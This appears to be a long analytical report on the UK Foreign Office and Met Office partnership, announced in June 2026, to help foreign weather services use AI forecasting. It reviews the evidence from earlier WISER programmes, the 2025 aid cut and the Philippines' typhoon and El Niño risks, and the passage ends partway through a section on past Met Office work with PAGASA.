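# The UK Foreign Office and Met Office partnership on AI weather forecasting

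## What the UK announced in June 2026

The FCDO–Met Office Strategic Partnership is meant to help weather services in other countries use artificial intelligence to forecast extreme weather. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), or Foreign Office, runs the UK's diplomacy and most of its overseas aid. The Met Office is the UK's national weather service. They announced the partnership on 22 June 2026, during London Climate Action Week, an annual series of events on climate policy. AI forecasting here means predicting the weather with a neural network trained on past weather. Most weather services still rely on an older method, which computes future weather from the equations of physics.

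The fullest public account is a Foreign Office press release, *UK launches new AI partnership to boost climate security*. It quotes Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, and Simon Brown, then acting chief executive of the Met Office. The Foreign Office opens its diplomatic network, offers help on the ground through embassies such as the one in Manila, and tries to connect British technology and expertise with the countries taking part. "UK experts" share data and models, strengthen local capacity and give technical training. The release does not specify which organisation these experts come from, but the Met Office is the only forecasting body it mentions.

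Work starts in the Philippines, which has a densely populated coast in the middle of the western Pacific typhoon belt. The release describes the other locations only as parts of Africa, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific.

Brown also published a launch statement on the Met Office's site. *Turning science into action* groups the work under scientific expertise, operational capability and "partnership delivery", which means combining Met Office science with FCDO's diplomatic reach and political knowledge. It gives no sum of money, date or target. More surprisingly, it doesn't mention AI or the Philippines, both of which FCDO put at the front of its release. The partnership may be a broad agreement between two institutions that have worked together for years, with AI forecasting as the part FCDO chose to advertise. If so, the Met Office could do a good deal of useful work under the partnership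 that has little to do with AI, and anyone judging the AI part would have to assess it separately.

### Commitments and aims

Most of the release describes results the government hopes for, and a smaller part describes what British officials and scientists will do. These call for different kinds of evidence, so they are best considered separately.

The UK committed to sharing data and models, providing training and support from embassies, and beginning in the Philippines. An outsider could check each commitment by asking the Philippine weather service what it had received, but the release gives no quantities. Its wording also allows three readings of "share a model". The Met Office might send finished forecast maps, hand over the trained network so that a weather service can run it on its own computers, or also hand over the code and training data so that local scientists can retrain the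 network on their own measurements. A service that gets only the maps depends on the Met Office continuing to send them. A service that gets everything needs computers to run the network and staff who understand it, and will still need them long after the training ends.

The aims are far larger. The partnership is meant to help weather services "better predict, withstand and recover from extreme weather events", and so to reduce damage, protect livelihoods and let communities rebuild sooner. The release also lists gains in global food and energy security among the expected benefits. Of these aims, forecasters control only prediction. A good forecast can get people out of a house before a typhoon arrives, but the strength of the roof depends on builders and money, and recovery depends mostly on money. A fall in storm damage would not be enough to show that the partnership had worked, because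 damage also varies with the weather. The Philippines might have a quiet typhoon season in 2027 and a terrible one in 2028, for example. Measuring the partnership's effect would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if people had acted on the old forecasts.

Brown said that forecasts and warnings make a difference only when they are "timely, trusted and actionable". This standard is more modest, and it is easier to use because a weather service and its public can report on all three properties for each storm.

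### The sums announced the same day

The Foreign Office announced four things on 22 June and gave a funding figure for all of them except the partnership. The largest sum, £88 million, extends Transforming Energy Access, a programme that spreads clean power such as pay-as-you-go solar batteries and small local grids across sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Indo-Pacific. Another £39 million goes to SCALE, a new research programme on how countries can adapt to climate change and pay for it. The remaining £3 million goes to the Technical Assistance Facility, which supports disaster insurance that pays governments quickly after events such as hurricanes. The Foreign Office did not assign any of this £130 million to weather forecasting. Some SCALE research might prove relevant to warnings, but the programme's description includes no commitment to that.

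The Independent's *UK to fund AI weather forecasting as ‘super’ El Niño threatens wave* (2026) mentioned funding in its headline and said that the FCDO and the Met Office would introduce the systems across parts of Africa and South-East Asia "in the coming ...". The release makes neither claim. It uses the phrase "in the coming months" and pairs South-East Asia with Africa in a sentence about where El Niño is likely to bring extreme weather. The newspaper may have confused that sentence with the plans for the partnership, or it may have had a briefing that went further than the published text. Global Government Forum's *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks* (2026), a summary for civil servants published a day later, kept the three sums separate from the partnership and gave no timetable.

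The headline uses the words "to fund", but the release gives no figure to show that the government has set aside new money for AI forecasting, and the announcement followed a cut in the UK's aid budget. The wording is partly justified, since British taxpayers pay the salaries of the embassy staff and Met Office scientists involved. The partnership may also draw on existing budgets, such as that of WISER (Weather and Climate Information Services), the UK aid programme for weather services that began in 2015 and whose record is cited in the release. The size of the budget matters more than the low cost of running a trained network might suggest, because rain gauges, reliable internet connections and several years of a trainer's time are expensive.

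### Three claims for AI forecasting

According to the release, machine learning can deliver forecasts "significantly faster, with more accuracy and at much lower cost" than existing models. The sentence follows a quotation from Brown, and the layout makes it hard to tell whether the words are Brown's or the department's. Global Government Forum attributed them to the government. The claims about speed, accuracy and cost are separate, and one could be true even if another is false.

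Speed is the easiest claim to accept, as long as it refers to computing. A trained network can produce in minutes a forecast that takes a physics-based model hours on a supercomputer. A weather service can use the time saved to issue its forecast earlier or run the model more often. But a faster model doesn't shorten the hours that measurements may take to arrive, or that a warning may take to travel from the capital to a fishing village. Where those delays make up most of the wait, it will barely change when people hear of a storm.

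A claim about a forecasting model's accuracy is meaningful only if it specifies what is being forecast, where, how far ahead, and what the model is being compared with. A model can predict a typhoon's position correctly but underestimate its winds, or do well on average over Europe but badly on afternoon downpours in Mindanao. The relevant comparison for the Philippines is with whatever its forecasters already use, but the release does not state what that is or how well it performs.

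Cost comparisons usually cover the electricity and computer time for a single forecast. They tend to leave out the cost of training the model, producing its training data, and running the observing network that supplies every forecast's starting point. A country that receives a finished model does not pay to train it, which is a real advantage, but it still has to pay for its own observations and staff.

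The Met Office's *Machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability* describes a test of ACE2, a network from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, on forecasts for the season ahead. ACE2 needed far less computing power than existing methods, and its performance was comparable but lower. That might be an excellent trade-off for a weather service without a supercomputer, but it shows that methods needing less computing power are not always more accurate. Chris Kent, who led the research, noted that AI methods had already shown skill at short range, so the seasonal result should not lower expectations for a three-day typhoon forecast, though each claim still needs its own test.

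FastNet, the Met Office's own AI weather model, was "not yet operational", according to an undated article in Meteorological Technology International. The June release does not identify the model that partner countries will receive.

### Why the UK wants to do this

The government gave humanitarian reasons for the partnership, but it put security first. The Foreign Office said the partnership reflected the foreign secretary's priority of security, with climate security "underpinning all other forms". Cooper argued that disasters abroad interrupt trade and supply chains, so British households pay more for food and energy. The El Niño then developing in the Pacific added some urgency, since forecasters expected it to be exceptionally strong. Madge, in *An ‘unprecedented’ El Niño and its implications for the weather forecast*, described it as the largest in living memory.

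The release also gives a commercial motive, describing a "modern approach to development" that goes beyond aid to seek growth, jobs and trade, with the UK as "an investor and partner rather than a donor". Brown also expresses the hope of "positioning the UK as global leaders in this space". The UK has a technical interest too, which the release does not mention. Because weather crosses borders, every global forecast, including the one for Britain, uses measurements from other countries, so a better-equipped weather service in Manila or Nairobi could in time improve the forecast for Manchester.

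There is nothing wrong with these motives, and they support much of the same work. A good forecast that helps a Filipino farmer save a rice crop benefits the farmer and, very slightly, the world rice market. But the motives could conflict over particular choices. If the best model for Philippine rainfall were an open one from another country, a humanitarian programme would install it, while a programme for promoting British technology would have a reason not to. The motives could also conflict over which country to work in next, because the countries most exposed to storms and with the weakest weather services might not be those where the UK has the most trade or diplomatic interest. The release gives no rule for settling such cases.

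### The months since the launch

Searches of the web and news reports up to early December 2026 found no signed text of the partnership, no budget or timetable, no agreement with a named partner abroad, and no report of progress. Such documents may still exist. The searches did not cover the annual reports of FCDO and the Met Office or the government's register of aid projects, where a budget line is most likely to appear.

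The most striking gap in the June 2026 release is that it does not mention PAGASA, the Philippine national weather service, even though the Met Office has formally partnered with the agency before. DevelopmentAid's *Met Office and DOST PAGASA partners to enhance weather services* records that a Met Office director and the head of PAGASA signed a three-year agreement on weather research on 21 July 2017.

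The label "strategic partnership" is not very informative, because the Met Office uses it freely. Its *Building trust with innovative strategic partnerships* mentions a number of them in place less than six months after the launch of a new corporate strategy. One from that period, with the BBC, gives a rough idea of how long such partnerships take to produce a service. The BBC announced it in July 2025, according to Advanced Television's *BBC opening weather centre at Met Office HQ* (2026), and it went live on 26 November 2026, with hourly forecasts for ten days ahead and Met Office warnings in the BBC's weather app. These two large organisations in the same country took sixteen months to go from announcement to service, so the lack of news in the five months since the FCDO launch is weak evidence of trouble. A continued lack of news by the end of 2027 would be stronger evidence.

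Both people who spoke for the partnership in June have since left the posts they held then. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July (Xinhua, *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet*, 2026), and the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Ed Miliband as the new foreign secretary and Cooper as health secretary. At the Met Office, Brown was still acting chief executive at the end of July. Penny Endersby, first appointed in 2018, was back in the post by 26 November; Linden (2026), in *BBC and Met Office launch new weather partnership*, quotes her as chief executive. A programme that rests on a press release is more exposed to a change of minister than one with a budget and a contract, because the new minister can let it lapse without cancelling anything.

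### How measurements become a warning

A weather forecast begins with measurements of temperature, pressure, wind and moisture from weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft, radars and satellites. There are never enough of these measurements, and even the Met Office uses readings from private individuals' equipment and other outside sources. Bruce Truscott, its associate director of observations, told Meteorological Technology International that these readings make "an increasingly significant contribution". Gaps in coverage are much wider over the open ocean and in countries with few stations.

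A computer fills the gaps by adjusting a forecast made a few hours earlier to fit the new measurements. This gives a best estimate of the current atmosphere, known as the starting conditions. A physics-based model then calculates how the atmosphere will change from there by solving equations of motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. An AI weather model instead applies patterns it learned from past weather, generally from a reanalysis, which is a consistent reconstruction of several decades of weather on a grid of points. Errors in the starting conditions make both kinds of forecast less accurate, and most AI models currently take their starting conditions from a physics-based system.

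Lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the event it predicts. A forecast issued on Monday for a storm on Thursday has a lead time of three days. Errors grow as lead time increases, so forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 30 of its 50 members predict more than 100 millimetres of rain in a province, the forecaster can put the chance at about 60 per cent, provided that past ensembles have proved reliable. The simplest baseline for judging any forecast is climatology, the usual weather for the place and season. In a month when rain usually falls on two days out of three, a forecaster could give a 67 per cent chance of rain every day without using a model, so a model is useful only if it does better than that.

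A human forecaster then compares the models, allows for their known faults and decides whether to issue a warning. A useful warning tells people where and when the danger will come, how bad it may be and what they should do. It has to reach them by radio, telephone or a knock on the door while they can still act. PAGASA's administrator, Nathaniel Servando, said much the same in GovInsider's *AI supercharges satellite data for proactive disaster risk management in the Philippines*, where he described the agency's task as now going beyond accuracy to making its information accessible to the public and useful for protecting communities.

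## What earlier UK weather programmes abroad achieved

The hard part of helping another country's weather service is making the help last, and the UK has a record to learn from. The Foreign Office says the AI partnership builds on WISER, a programme it funds and the Met Office runs. WISER gives grants and technical help to national weather services and regional climate centres, and to the charities, broadcasters and universities that carry forecasts to farmers and fishers. *Weather and Climate Information Services* (Conroy, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the parts of WISER that had already closed. Its annexes give the planned dates and budget of each phase.

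| Programme | Region | Planned dates | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISER 1 and 2 | East Africa, with one project in the Sahel | 2015–2022 | £31.8 million |
| Asia Regional Resilience to a Changing Climate (ARRCC), Met Office part | South Asia | 2018–2022 | £18 million |
| WISER MENA | Middle East and North Africa | 2022–2026 | £5 million |
| WISER Africa | Africa | 2022–2027 | £15.7 million |
| WISER Asia Pacific | Indo-Pacific | 2023–2029 | £18 million |

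Together these budgets total £88.5 million over fourteen years. The government announced a similar amount of funding for clean energy alone on the day it launched the AI partnership.

The programmes funded many small projects. The first African one paid for 17, at an average of under £2 million each, and the South Asian one paid for 30. In Nairobi, a project called DARAJA recruited residents of informal settlements to text forecasts to their neighbours. BBC Media Action, the BBC's charity, ran WeatherWise, which trained radio journalists in East Africa to explain forecasts to listeners. In Bangladesh and Nepal, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center combined Met Office weather data with a University of Cambridge model of how crop disease spreads, and sent warnings to wheat growers. According to a Met Office bulletin, a later grant of £2 million went to a team under the UK's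 National Centre for Atmospheric Science and the University of Leeds. The team is to bring early warnings to city residents in South Africa, Zambia and Mozambique. Leeds researchers are also developing AI methods for forecasting African storms.

### Storm warnings on Lake Victoria

WISER's best-known project, the High Impact Weather Lake System (HIGHWAY), tried to prevent drownings on Lake Victoria, where the wind can turn dangerous with little notice. Fishing families in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda depend on the lake. The project began in 2017 and spent four years testing a warning system. Forecasters used detailed local observations to produce new marine forecasts, and the warnings reached the shore as coloured flags and phone messages. Eos' *Forecasters Navigate a HIGHWAY to Success Around Lake Victoria* describes how a fisher who sees the flag can put off a trip, and a trader can buy less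 fish that day. According to a Met Office leaflet, the forecasts also helped the thousands of women who dry fish in the open, where rain rots it.

*Early warnings protect lives on Africa's Lake Victoria*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, credits the project with cutting weather-related deaths on the lake by 30 per cent, or more than 300 a year. It puts the economic benefit at $44 million a year and the ratio of benefits to costs at 16 to 1. A scientific paper on the project, *Taking the HIGHWAY to Save Lives on Lake Victoria*, is less certain about the deaths, and says only that a 30 per cent fall "is likely to have occurred".

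The figure of 300 lives saved appears to be 30 per cent of about 1,000 drownings a year, the estimate in the Met Office leaflet. But Majodina, WMO's representative for eastern and southern Africa, put the toll on the lake at up to 5,000 a year in a blog post about the same project. When estimates of the toll differ fivefold, a 30 per cent fall is hard to measure. The project did survey drownings, but the survey that Conroy and colleagues list covered only the Kenyan part of the lake from 2017 to 2020, and fewer boats may have gone out in 2020 because of the pandemic. The $44 million figure includes the value of the lives saved, so it is uncertain for the same reason.

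There is better evidence that people used the forecasts. In the project's own study of its benefits, about 75 per cent of people said they used them to decide whether and when to travel on the lake. People can exaggerate in surveys, but these respondents were at least describing something they had done.

### Research partnerships

The Met Office also works with partners in Brazil, China, India, South Africa, Kenya and Southeast Asia through a research programme, the Weather and Climate Science for Service Partnership (WCSSP). A government fund for scientific cooperation pays for the programme. The Met Office's *International Science Partnerships Fund (ISPF)* describes the fund but does not give a budget for WCSSP. The same fund supports AI4Climate, in which British and South African scientists use machine learning to produce local climate projections faster.

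Research cooperation and aid to weather services overlap, but they have different measures of success. A research project succeeds if it produces a better method, even if no forecaster uses it for years, while aid succeeds only if the weather service can do something new and keep doing it after the visitors leave. Partners such as China and India have large scientific institutions that can turn a new method into a daily forecast themselves. A service with a handful of forecasters usually can't, and needs help with computers, maintenance and staff as well as science. The AI partnership promises both research cooperation and aid, since sharing a model resembles the first and training people to run it every day is closer to the second.

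### The November 2024 evaluation

In September 2023, FCDO commissioned a consortium led by Tropical Health to evaluate WISER. Conroy and colleagues covered the two early African phases and ARRCC, the three programmes that had closed. They asked which ways of designing a service with its users had worked best, what the projects had taught about running such programmes, and whether better information had changed anyone's decisions. They also asked what had helped or hindered the use of that information, and what had lasted after the funding ended.

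The evaluators coded 62 documents from a library of 160 and interviewed 112 people, including 22 from weather services and 20 from the Met Office or FCDO. They studied Bangladesh, Nepal and Kenya in more depth. They surveyed 625 people in Kenya and Bangladesh, and held 20 group discussions in Kenya with farmers, herders, fishers and fish sellers. They graded each of their 19 findings by the strength of its evidence.

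The evaluation was a serious but limited attempt to find out what had happened. Most of the documents came from people who had designed or run the projects, and several weather services never agreed to an interview. The wheat centre did not share where it had worked, despite repeated requests, so the evaluators interviewed farmers in districts with wheat disease without knowing whether the project had reached them. They warned against generalising from this evidence. They presented their draft findings to FCDO, the Met Office and project partners at a series of workshops, and made significant changes in response. FCDO and the Met Office both rejected an early recommendation that WISER should stop promising to make households more resilient, which the evaluators had made because this had been so hard to prove.

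The evaluation's only evidence on forecast quality is the opinions of people who used the forecasts. Fishers at Kendu Bay on Lake Victoria complained that radio forecasts were inaccurate and too general, and many trusted older fishermen more. Herders in Turkana, in northern Kenya, wanted forecasts for smaller areas so that they would not move their animals blindly. These opinions do not show whether WISER made forecasts more accurate, so the AI partnership cannot use them as a baseline for measuring improvement.

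The evidence on whether people used forecasts is fuller and mostly encouraging. At Kendu Bay, 72 per cent of people who had heard weather information on the radio between 2018 and 2020 said they had used it, compared with 71 per cent for 2024. The share of fishers who had changed when or where they fished rose from 37 to 43 per cent. But many people had listened to stations other than the one WISER supported, and the answers for 2018 to 2020 relied on memories of decisions made at least four years earlier. The survey shows that forecasts affect decisions around the lake, but not how much of that is due to WISER.

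In the Bangladesh survey, at least 90 per cent of government farm advisers believed that farmers changed their planting, harvesting or choice of crop because of the forecasts and disease warnings the advisers passed on. But farmers in the same districts overwhelmingly said the forecasts and warnings were not useful, and wanted them to be clearer, more regular and more local. A senior official at the Bangladesh Meteorological Department drew a similar conclusion: "Users don't want to receive forecasts; they want advice on action." An evaluation of the AI partnership could easily miss farmers' dissatisfaction if it interviewed only forecasters and officials.

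### Measured and modelled benefits

WISER's largest benefit figures are estimates. The early African programme reported that 8.16 million people had become more resilient, against a target of 14 million. It reached the 8.16 million by adding figures from four projects to one further count of 469,000. Conroy and colleagues found that WISER's large claims were often extrapolated from data the projects had collected about themselves, with little or no record of the calculations. Several projects ran surveys before and after their work, but the "before" data in WISER's resilience studies came from surveys held after activities had begun.

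The same programme reported that 482,219 households were using new or improved weather services. That works out to about 17 of the 8.16 million newly resilient people for every household using a service, far more than live in a typical household. The two figures may cover different projects, and the 8.16 million may include people who benefited indirectly.

Other estimates have similar weaknesses. The programme claimed to have helped avoid over £207 million of losses in East Africa, a figure that must come from a model or a set of assumptions. In Bangladesh, the wheat project surveyed 678 farm advisers, who reported passing warnings to an average of 385 farmers each. From this it estimated that messages had reached 504,000 farmers. ARRCC reported helping about 2.3 million people adapt to climate change, and no independent body checked the figure.

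In the evaluation's own surveys, the researchers counted what people said they had received and done. This is weaker evidence than observing them, but stronger than multiplying the number of listeners by an assumed benefit. The researchers gave a "medium low" grade to the evidence that tailored forecasts let people protect themselves from extreme weather.

The evaluation did not assess value for money. In Asia, FCDO had not asked the Met Office for data on it, and the two had agreed early on not to collect data on outcomes. FCDO's reply to the evaluation, *Weather and Climate Information Services (WISER)*, accepts the main recommendations and promises more work on value for money and a common set of measures. It also promises a way to evaluate the current programmes when they end. WISER MENA is due to finish in 2026, so the first of those evaluations should come soon.

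### After the money stopped

Conroy and colleagues found that results only partly lasted after projects ended and would probably fade without further support. One reason was that WISER's designers do not appear to have planned for the services to continue. Conroy and colleagues gave the evidence for both findings their highest grade.

DARAJA's forecasts reached fewer people after small payments to its volunteers stopped. While WISER funded the project, the volunteers in Nairobi, known as Weather Mtaani leaders, received money for phone credit. One described a payment of 500 Kenyan shillings a month, only a few pounds. Without the payments, many had no credit to send forecasts. Evaluators surveyed 134 people on the volunteers' contact lists and found that 81 per cent had received forecasts during the project, usually every week. By 2024 the share was 60 per cent, and only about 24 people had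 received one in the past month.

The network was still active, however. Nearly three in ten of those contacts had joined in 2023 or 2024, well after the original project, and DARAJA had secured £250,000 of outside money for a second phase. Before floods hit Nairobi in 2024, three-quarters of the contacts had received information from a volunteer, and 94 per cent of those said it had helped them prepare. A service can therefore decline badly and still be useful in an emergency, though it would be rash to plan for that.

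Elsewhere in Kenya, the weak point was staff turnover. WISER trained county weather officers to turn national forecasts into local ones, and farmers came to want them. But the Kenya Meteorological Department moves its county staff every few years. Where nobody had budgeted to train the replacements, the local forecasts stopped, and farmers lost some of the trust the earlier officers had built.

Some projects never produced a service. One set out to collect measurements from instruments on Kenya Airways aircraft, which would have given forecasters badly needed data from above the ground. Purchases ran late, the pandemic grounded flights, and not every aircraft had the software. The weather department also lacked the capacity to analyse the data or use it in forecasts. A British team that installed a working AI model in a partner country could meet the same problem if nobody there had the time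 or training to use its output every day.

Pakistan is the most encouraging case. Met Office scientists offered to produce a gridded record of the country's past weather, but the Pakistan Meteorological Department asked them to help its own staff produce it. The department's scientists gathered the data from other departments and continued the work after WISER ended. They also extended a pilot that forecast the effects of weather, such as crop damage, to new parts of the country. The evaluators reported that FCDO then left Pakistan out of the next programme, and they feared that some of this progress would be lost.

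### What the next programme should copy

The contrast between Pakistan and Bangladesh is a good argument for building skills rather than supplying products. In Bangladesh, a non-governmental institute worked with the Met Office for years on a model of sea-level rise along the coast. The model may have influenced national planning, but the institute has no money to run it or update its data. Conroy and colleagues thought the model would probably have lasted longer if government staff had been involved. One Bangladeshi official said that the Met Office "didn't ask us about our needs".

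Skills can also be lost, as the Kenyan counties found. The Met Office's work in Bangladesh lost its leadership when the country's head of forecasting retired, and Nepal had so few forecasters that the British embassy and a charity each paid for a post for a time. A lesson for the AI partnership is to train several people in each service and leave a course that local staff can teach. ICPAC, the regional climate centre for East Africa, recommends writing the collection of users' feedback into people's roles, so that it doesn't depend on one keen forecaster.

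Working through regional centres let ARRCC reach many more weather services than it could have supported one by one, and all twelve in the South Asian region attended training there. In East Africa, WISER helped ICPAC acquire a supercomputer and create online maps and tools that national services could use for their own forecasts. Kenya and Ethiopia made good use of them, but Uganda's internet connection and servers were so poor that it had to take a fixed copy without current data. Somalia and South Sudan lacked the money and trained staff to use the tools properly.

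A regional centre is therefore an efficient way to help services that already function. The weakest services need direct help, and regional programmes can spread the money too thinly to provide it. Politics can also hamper regional work, as it did in South Asia, where some countries would not share data and staff had trouble getting visas. The AI partnership avoids these problems by starting with a single country, but each new country may then cost nearly as much as the first.

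The evidence is less clear on how long programmes should last. Short projects lost momentum, and Met Office staff spoke of a funding "cliff edge" when ARRCC closed and its successor started late. By then the Bangladeshi weather service had built up a team on climate projections, which the new programme no longer supported. But long support is not enough by itself. East African forecasters and users meet at least twice a year to agree on the seasonal outlook, and after a decade of foreign funding these meetings still rely heavily on donors. A modest commitment over many years would probably work better, with the partner government paying an agreed share of the running costs from early on. WISER never tested this, so the argument for it rests on how the alternatives failed.

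The Met Office's good relations with its partners are an advantage however the new partnership is designed. Partners in Africa and Asia praised its training and willingness to share, and some were still asking it for advice years after their projects closed. They were less happy with its slow purchasing and financial paperwork. An FCDO official said, "UKMO are a technical organisation, it's become evident they are not a development organisation." The new partnership will still need someone to order computers on time, though FCDO's diplomats could help with the politics.

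### The aid cut and WISER's future

In February 2025 the government announced that it would cut aid by two-fifths, from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income, by 2027 to spend more on defence. Weather programmes have to compete with food, medicine and support for refugees for the remaining money.

FCDO reduced ARRCC's budget more than once while the programme was running, and partners often did not know how much money they would have. The Met Office had to scale down a study of what better forecasts were worth to farmers in Pakistan. Conroy and colleagues found that programme managers often cut monitoring first. Monitoring is easy to cut because farmers do not notice when it is gone, but these cuts are one reason so few of WISER's benefits are backed by good evidence. If managers respond to further cuts in the same way, nobody will be able to tell whether the AI forecasts were worth paying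 for.

*FCDO-Met Office collaboration with RIMES*, a set of 2025 slides by Shukla and Corbelli, sets out plans for WISER to continue through WISER Asia Pacific, which would support South Asian forecasting from 2025 to 2030. RIMES is a regional early-warning body for Africa and Asia. The slides put the wider Asian climate programme, which includes WISER, at £274 million up to 2031. Conroy and colleagues had given the same sum with an end date of 2029. If FCDO has spread an unchanged budget over two more years, average spending falls from about £39 million a year to £30 million, although the dates alone can't show how much the department has actually spent.

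The other two programmes are due to end sooner, with WISER MENA finishing in 2026. The evaluation's annexes give 2027 as WISER Africa's planned end date, but *Improving Weather and Climate Information Services Across Africa*, an account of the work by the contractor Athena Infonomics, gives 2026. Both programmes therefore come up for renewal as the aid cut approaches its full size. Their planned end dates do not show how much funding weather work has already lost in 2025 and 2026. A funded renewal would be better evidence of the government's commitment than launch events.

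The government argues that it should act as an investor because aid budgets are small relative to the need and London's financial firms have far more money than FCDO. It says public money should go where it attracts private capital and helps countries reform their own systems. WISER's record gives this argument some support. The early African programme reported attracting £28.8 million from elsewhere, nearly as much as its own budget, and ARRCC reported over £169.5 million. The wheat project, for example, later won a multimillion-dollar grant from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation for work in eight countries. But that grant was philanthropy, as was much of the other outside money the evaluators describe, so it does not show that investors will pay for weather warnings in the hope of a return.

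Anneliese Dodds, then the development minister, resigned over the cut, warning that it would take food and health care from people in desperate need and damage Britain's reputation. The investor approach is also hard to apply to weather warnings. A household will pay for a solar battery because it gets the electricity, but a red flag on a beach protects everyone who can see it, whether or not they have paid. The people who most need the warning are also the least able to buy it. Private money might pay for some of the equipment, but a government or donor usually has to cover the running costs of free public warnings. Money for running costs was what WISER's projects most often lacked when they ended.

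One partial answer is to charge large businesses and keep public warnings free. Under WISER, Kenya's state power company learned to use long-range forecasts to plan its reservoirs, and opened dams before heavy rain. A company like that might pay for tailored forecasts, and the income could help support warnings for fishers. But one official told the evaluators that some weather services feared losing their funding if other departments could make more money from the data than the services themselves could. FCDO has promised to work with weather services and private companies on long-term ways to pay for forecasts and warnings. The AI partnership will need such an arrangement in each country before British support ends.

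## Starting in the Philippines

The Philippines badly needs good forecasts, and its weather service, PAGASA, is able to use them. About 21 tropical cyclones affect the country in a usual year, and five or six strike it directly, according to the Met Office's 2017 case study *Improving resilience to severe weather and climate change in the Philippines*. Tropical cyclones are large rotating storms, and forecasters in the western Pacific call the strong ones typhoons. The country has more than 7,000 islands, and most of its communities are on the coast. PAGASA has worked with the Met Office's main physics-based model since 2016 and has several AI projects of its own.

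The Philippines is therefore a fairly easy country for an aid programme to start in. If AI forecasting succeeds in Manila, the UK will still have to show that the technology can help a weather service with few forecasters and little computing power. The country is much harder for a forecaster, because people there face several kinds of dangerous weather and each needs a different forecast.

The case study cites a 2014 World Bank estimate that natural disasters cause direct losses averaging 206 billion pesos a year, then worth $4.6 billion. That figure is old and covers all natural disasters, including earthquakes, which better weather forecasts would not help with. More recently, farming and fishing output between July and September 2026 was 5 per cent, or about 20.6 billion pesos, lower than a year earlier, according to The Filipino Post's *El Niño Deepens Philippine Farm Crisis* (2026).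 Rice production fell by 17.8 per cent. The agriculture department blamed both monsoon floods and the price of fertiliser, which had discouraged planting, so weather accounts for only part of the loss.

### Wind, surge, flood and drought

Typhoon Haiyan, known locally as Yolanda, killed more than 6,000 people in November 2013 and displaced millions. A global model predicted the storm's track accurately but underestimated its strength. The Met Office explains that the violent centre of a typhoon is too small for a global model's grid to capture, so the model smooths out the strongest winds.

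In a storm surge, a storm's wind and low pressure raise the sea and push it onto land. The height of the surge at a given village depends on the wind, the tide, and the shape of the bay and seabed, so a forecast that misplaces the landfall by a few tens of kilometres can predict the highest water in the wrong bay. A separate sea model usually calculates the surge from the weather model's winds and pressures. If those winds are too weak, the predicted surge will be too low.

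A storm can cause flooding in a city without passing over it. In August and September 2014, the cyclones Halong and Kalmaegi and a weaker, unnamed depression threatened Manila with flooding by strengthening the southwest monsoon, the moist wind that brings the western Philippines much of its rain. A map of the typhoon's path would have reassured people in the capital despite the risk. PAGASA needed a forecast of rain over the city, and the Met Office supplied detailed model output that PAGASA could use for its flood warnings.

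Drought builds up over months, so a farmer deciding whether to plant rice needs a forecast for the coming season. Even a perfect forecast for the next week is of little help with that decision.

### The El Niño of 2026

PAGASA was concerned about all of these dangers in June 2026 because an El Niño had just begun. El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific that recurs every few years and shifts rainfall around the tropics. PAGASA's *El Niño Advisory* (2026), issued on 9 June, gave a probability of more than 80 per cent that the warming would develop into a full event lasting into early 2027.

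Forecasters were less sure how strong the El Niño would become. The Climate Centre's *US scientists* (2026) reported on 11 June that the US weather agency NOAA put the chance of a "very strong" event at 63 per cent. In such an event, the sea is more than 2°C warmer than usual in the region NOAA monitors. In the Manila Bulletin's *PAGASA urges early preparation amid looming El Niño impacts* (2026), Ana Liza Solis, who heads PAGASA's climate monitoring and prediction section, cited models that put the chance at only 30 to 37 per cent. All 30 members of the ensemble in *June 2026 El Niño Predictions* (2026), from the American government laboratory GFDL, peaked above 2°C. Their agreement did not make the outcome certain, since all 30 came from one model and shared its faults.

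The most alarming forecasts came closest to what happened. On 3 December the WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) described the event as the strongest since modern records began in 1950. The WMO expected it to peak in December or January and gave it a nearly 100 per cent chance of lasting through March.

Ten-day weather models, whether AI or physics-based, do not predict El Niño, because the Pacific takes months to warm. Forecasters use seasonal models for that, which calculate changes in the ocean as well as the air. At most, a ten-day model includes the effect of sea temperatures on its start date on the weather that follows. The Foreign Office said El Niño made the partnership more urgent, which is reasonable if the aim is to forecast the storms and downpours of an El Niño year. For drought, PAGASA needs seasonal forecasts, and in the Met Office's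 own test, the AI model ACE2 performed somewhat worse at these than existing methods.

El Niño usually makes the Philippines drier, but not everywhere at once. PAGASA's *Seasonal Climate Outlook* (2026), dated 8 July, warned of dry spells and drought in some parts of the country while the southwest monsoon brought heavy rain to the western parts of Luzon (the largest island) and the Visayas (the central islands). It forecast below-normal rain over most of the country from October. The same El Niño could therefore bring a province floods in August and a water shortage in March.

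The effect on typhoons is also mixed. In April PAGASA's head, Nathaniel Servando, expected fewer cyclones but warned that they might grow into typhoons and super typhoons, as The Manila Times' *Fewer tropical cyclones forecast up to Oct* (2026) reported. Solis explained in GMA News' *PAGASA forecasts up to 13 tropical cyclones amid El Niño conditions* (2026) that cyclones form farther out in the Pacific during El Niño and carry either a lot of moisture or strong winds by the time they reach the Philippines. PAGASA's July outlook forecast six to 11 cyclones for July to September and three to six for the rest of the year. The combined range of nine to 17 is too wide to be of much use to a mayor deciding how much rice to store. Mayors need to know about each storm as it approaches, which a ten-day model can help with.

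By early November, the main concern had moved from floods to drought. PAGASA warned that twelve areas could be in drought by the end of the month (Guay, 2026, *PAGASA warns 12 areas may experience drought by end of November*). In October, its parent department, the Department of Science and Technology (DOST), had warned that drought or dry conditions could affect every province in March 2027 (Ramirez, 2026, *DOST*). The agriculture department counted about 2.26 million hectares of rice land as vulnerable. The partnership began too late to give forecasters a new model for most of the 2026 typhoon season, but in December there was still time for better seasonal advice to help with the drought.

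### Working with the Met Office since Haiyan

Before Haiyan struck, the Met Office had ties to PAGASA through WMO and a regional climate model that PAGASA used. These ties had grown closer after 2012, when the Philippine president asked for weather warnings at least six hours ahead. After Haiyan, UK aid paid for emergency relief and then for technical help. In one project in 2015 and 2016, British and Filipino scientists simulated how climate change might alter typhoons and ran two local pilots that trained over 100 people to use climate information.

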